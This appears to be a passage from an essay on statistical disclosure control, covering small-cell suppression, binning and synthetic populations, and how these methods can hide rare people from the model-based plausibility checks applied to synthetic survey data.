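| Under $150,000 | 940 | 31 | 971 |
| $150,000 or more | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| Total | 968 | 32 | 1,000 |

A neighbour would recognise the one woman in the second row. If another table divided the same groups by illness, the neighbour could learn her diagnosis. Many offices therefore withhold counts below a threshold, a practice called small-cell suppression. With a threshold of ten, the office hides the 1, but a reader can still recover it by subtracting 31 from 32. So the office has to hide all four inner numbers and publish only the totals. The hidden count could then be anything from 0 to 29.

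By withholding the count, the office has protected the woman but also hidden the evidence that someone like her exists. A lookup that treats the withheld count as zero will support a judge that rejects her as implausible, so it needs separate codes for "none" and "withheld".

Thresholds that researchers set for their own analyses can hide the same people. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares generated survey answers with real ones. One of its checks requires at least 20 real and five generated people in each category. Only three traits in its American census data met this requirement, and the study acknowledges not evaluating rarer combinations.

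Making values less exact can protect people without deleting their combination of traits. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* groups ages and incomes into bands, so a 73-year-old woman with an annual income of $178,900 might become a woman in her early seventies with an income above $150,000. She is harder to identify, but her profile still tests whether the judge accepts a well-off pensioner with schoolchildren.

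*Animarium* (2026), a simulated population based on Italian statistics, separates people's answers from their identities. It copies all 23 of a real respondent's answers about attitudes and health, but gives the same set to tens of invented people, so no set is unique to one record. The invented people's age, education and other demographic traits come from a distribution fitted to census totals. This method preserves unusual combinations of answers, but the link between those answers and the respondent's own family or job may be lost.

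*ProfileFoundry* screens its invented people for coincidental matches with real people. If a name or telephone number belongs to someone, the developer can change it without altering the life described. But a developer who also removed every profile describing a life like a real person's would remove the most accurate profiles of atypical people.

For the rarest groups, a statistical office could run the test on records it cannot release and publish only the results. For example, a statement that a filter rejected 12% of 400 people with rare combinations of traits identifies none of them. The records would have to stay on the office's computers, which is easier if the judge is an open-weight model the office can download.
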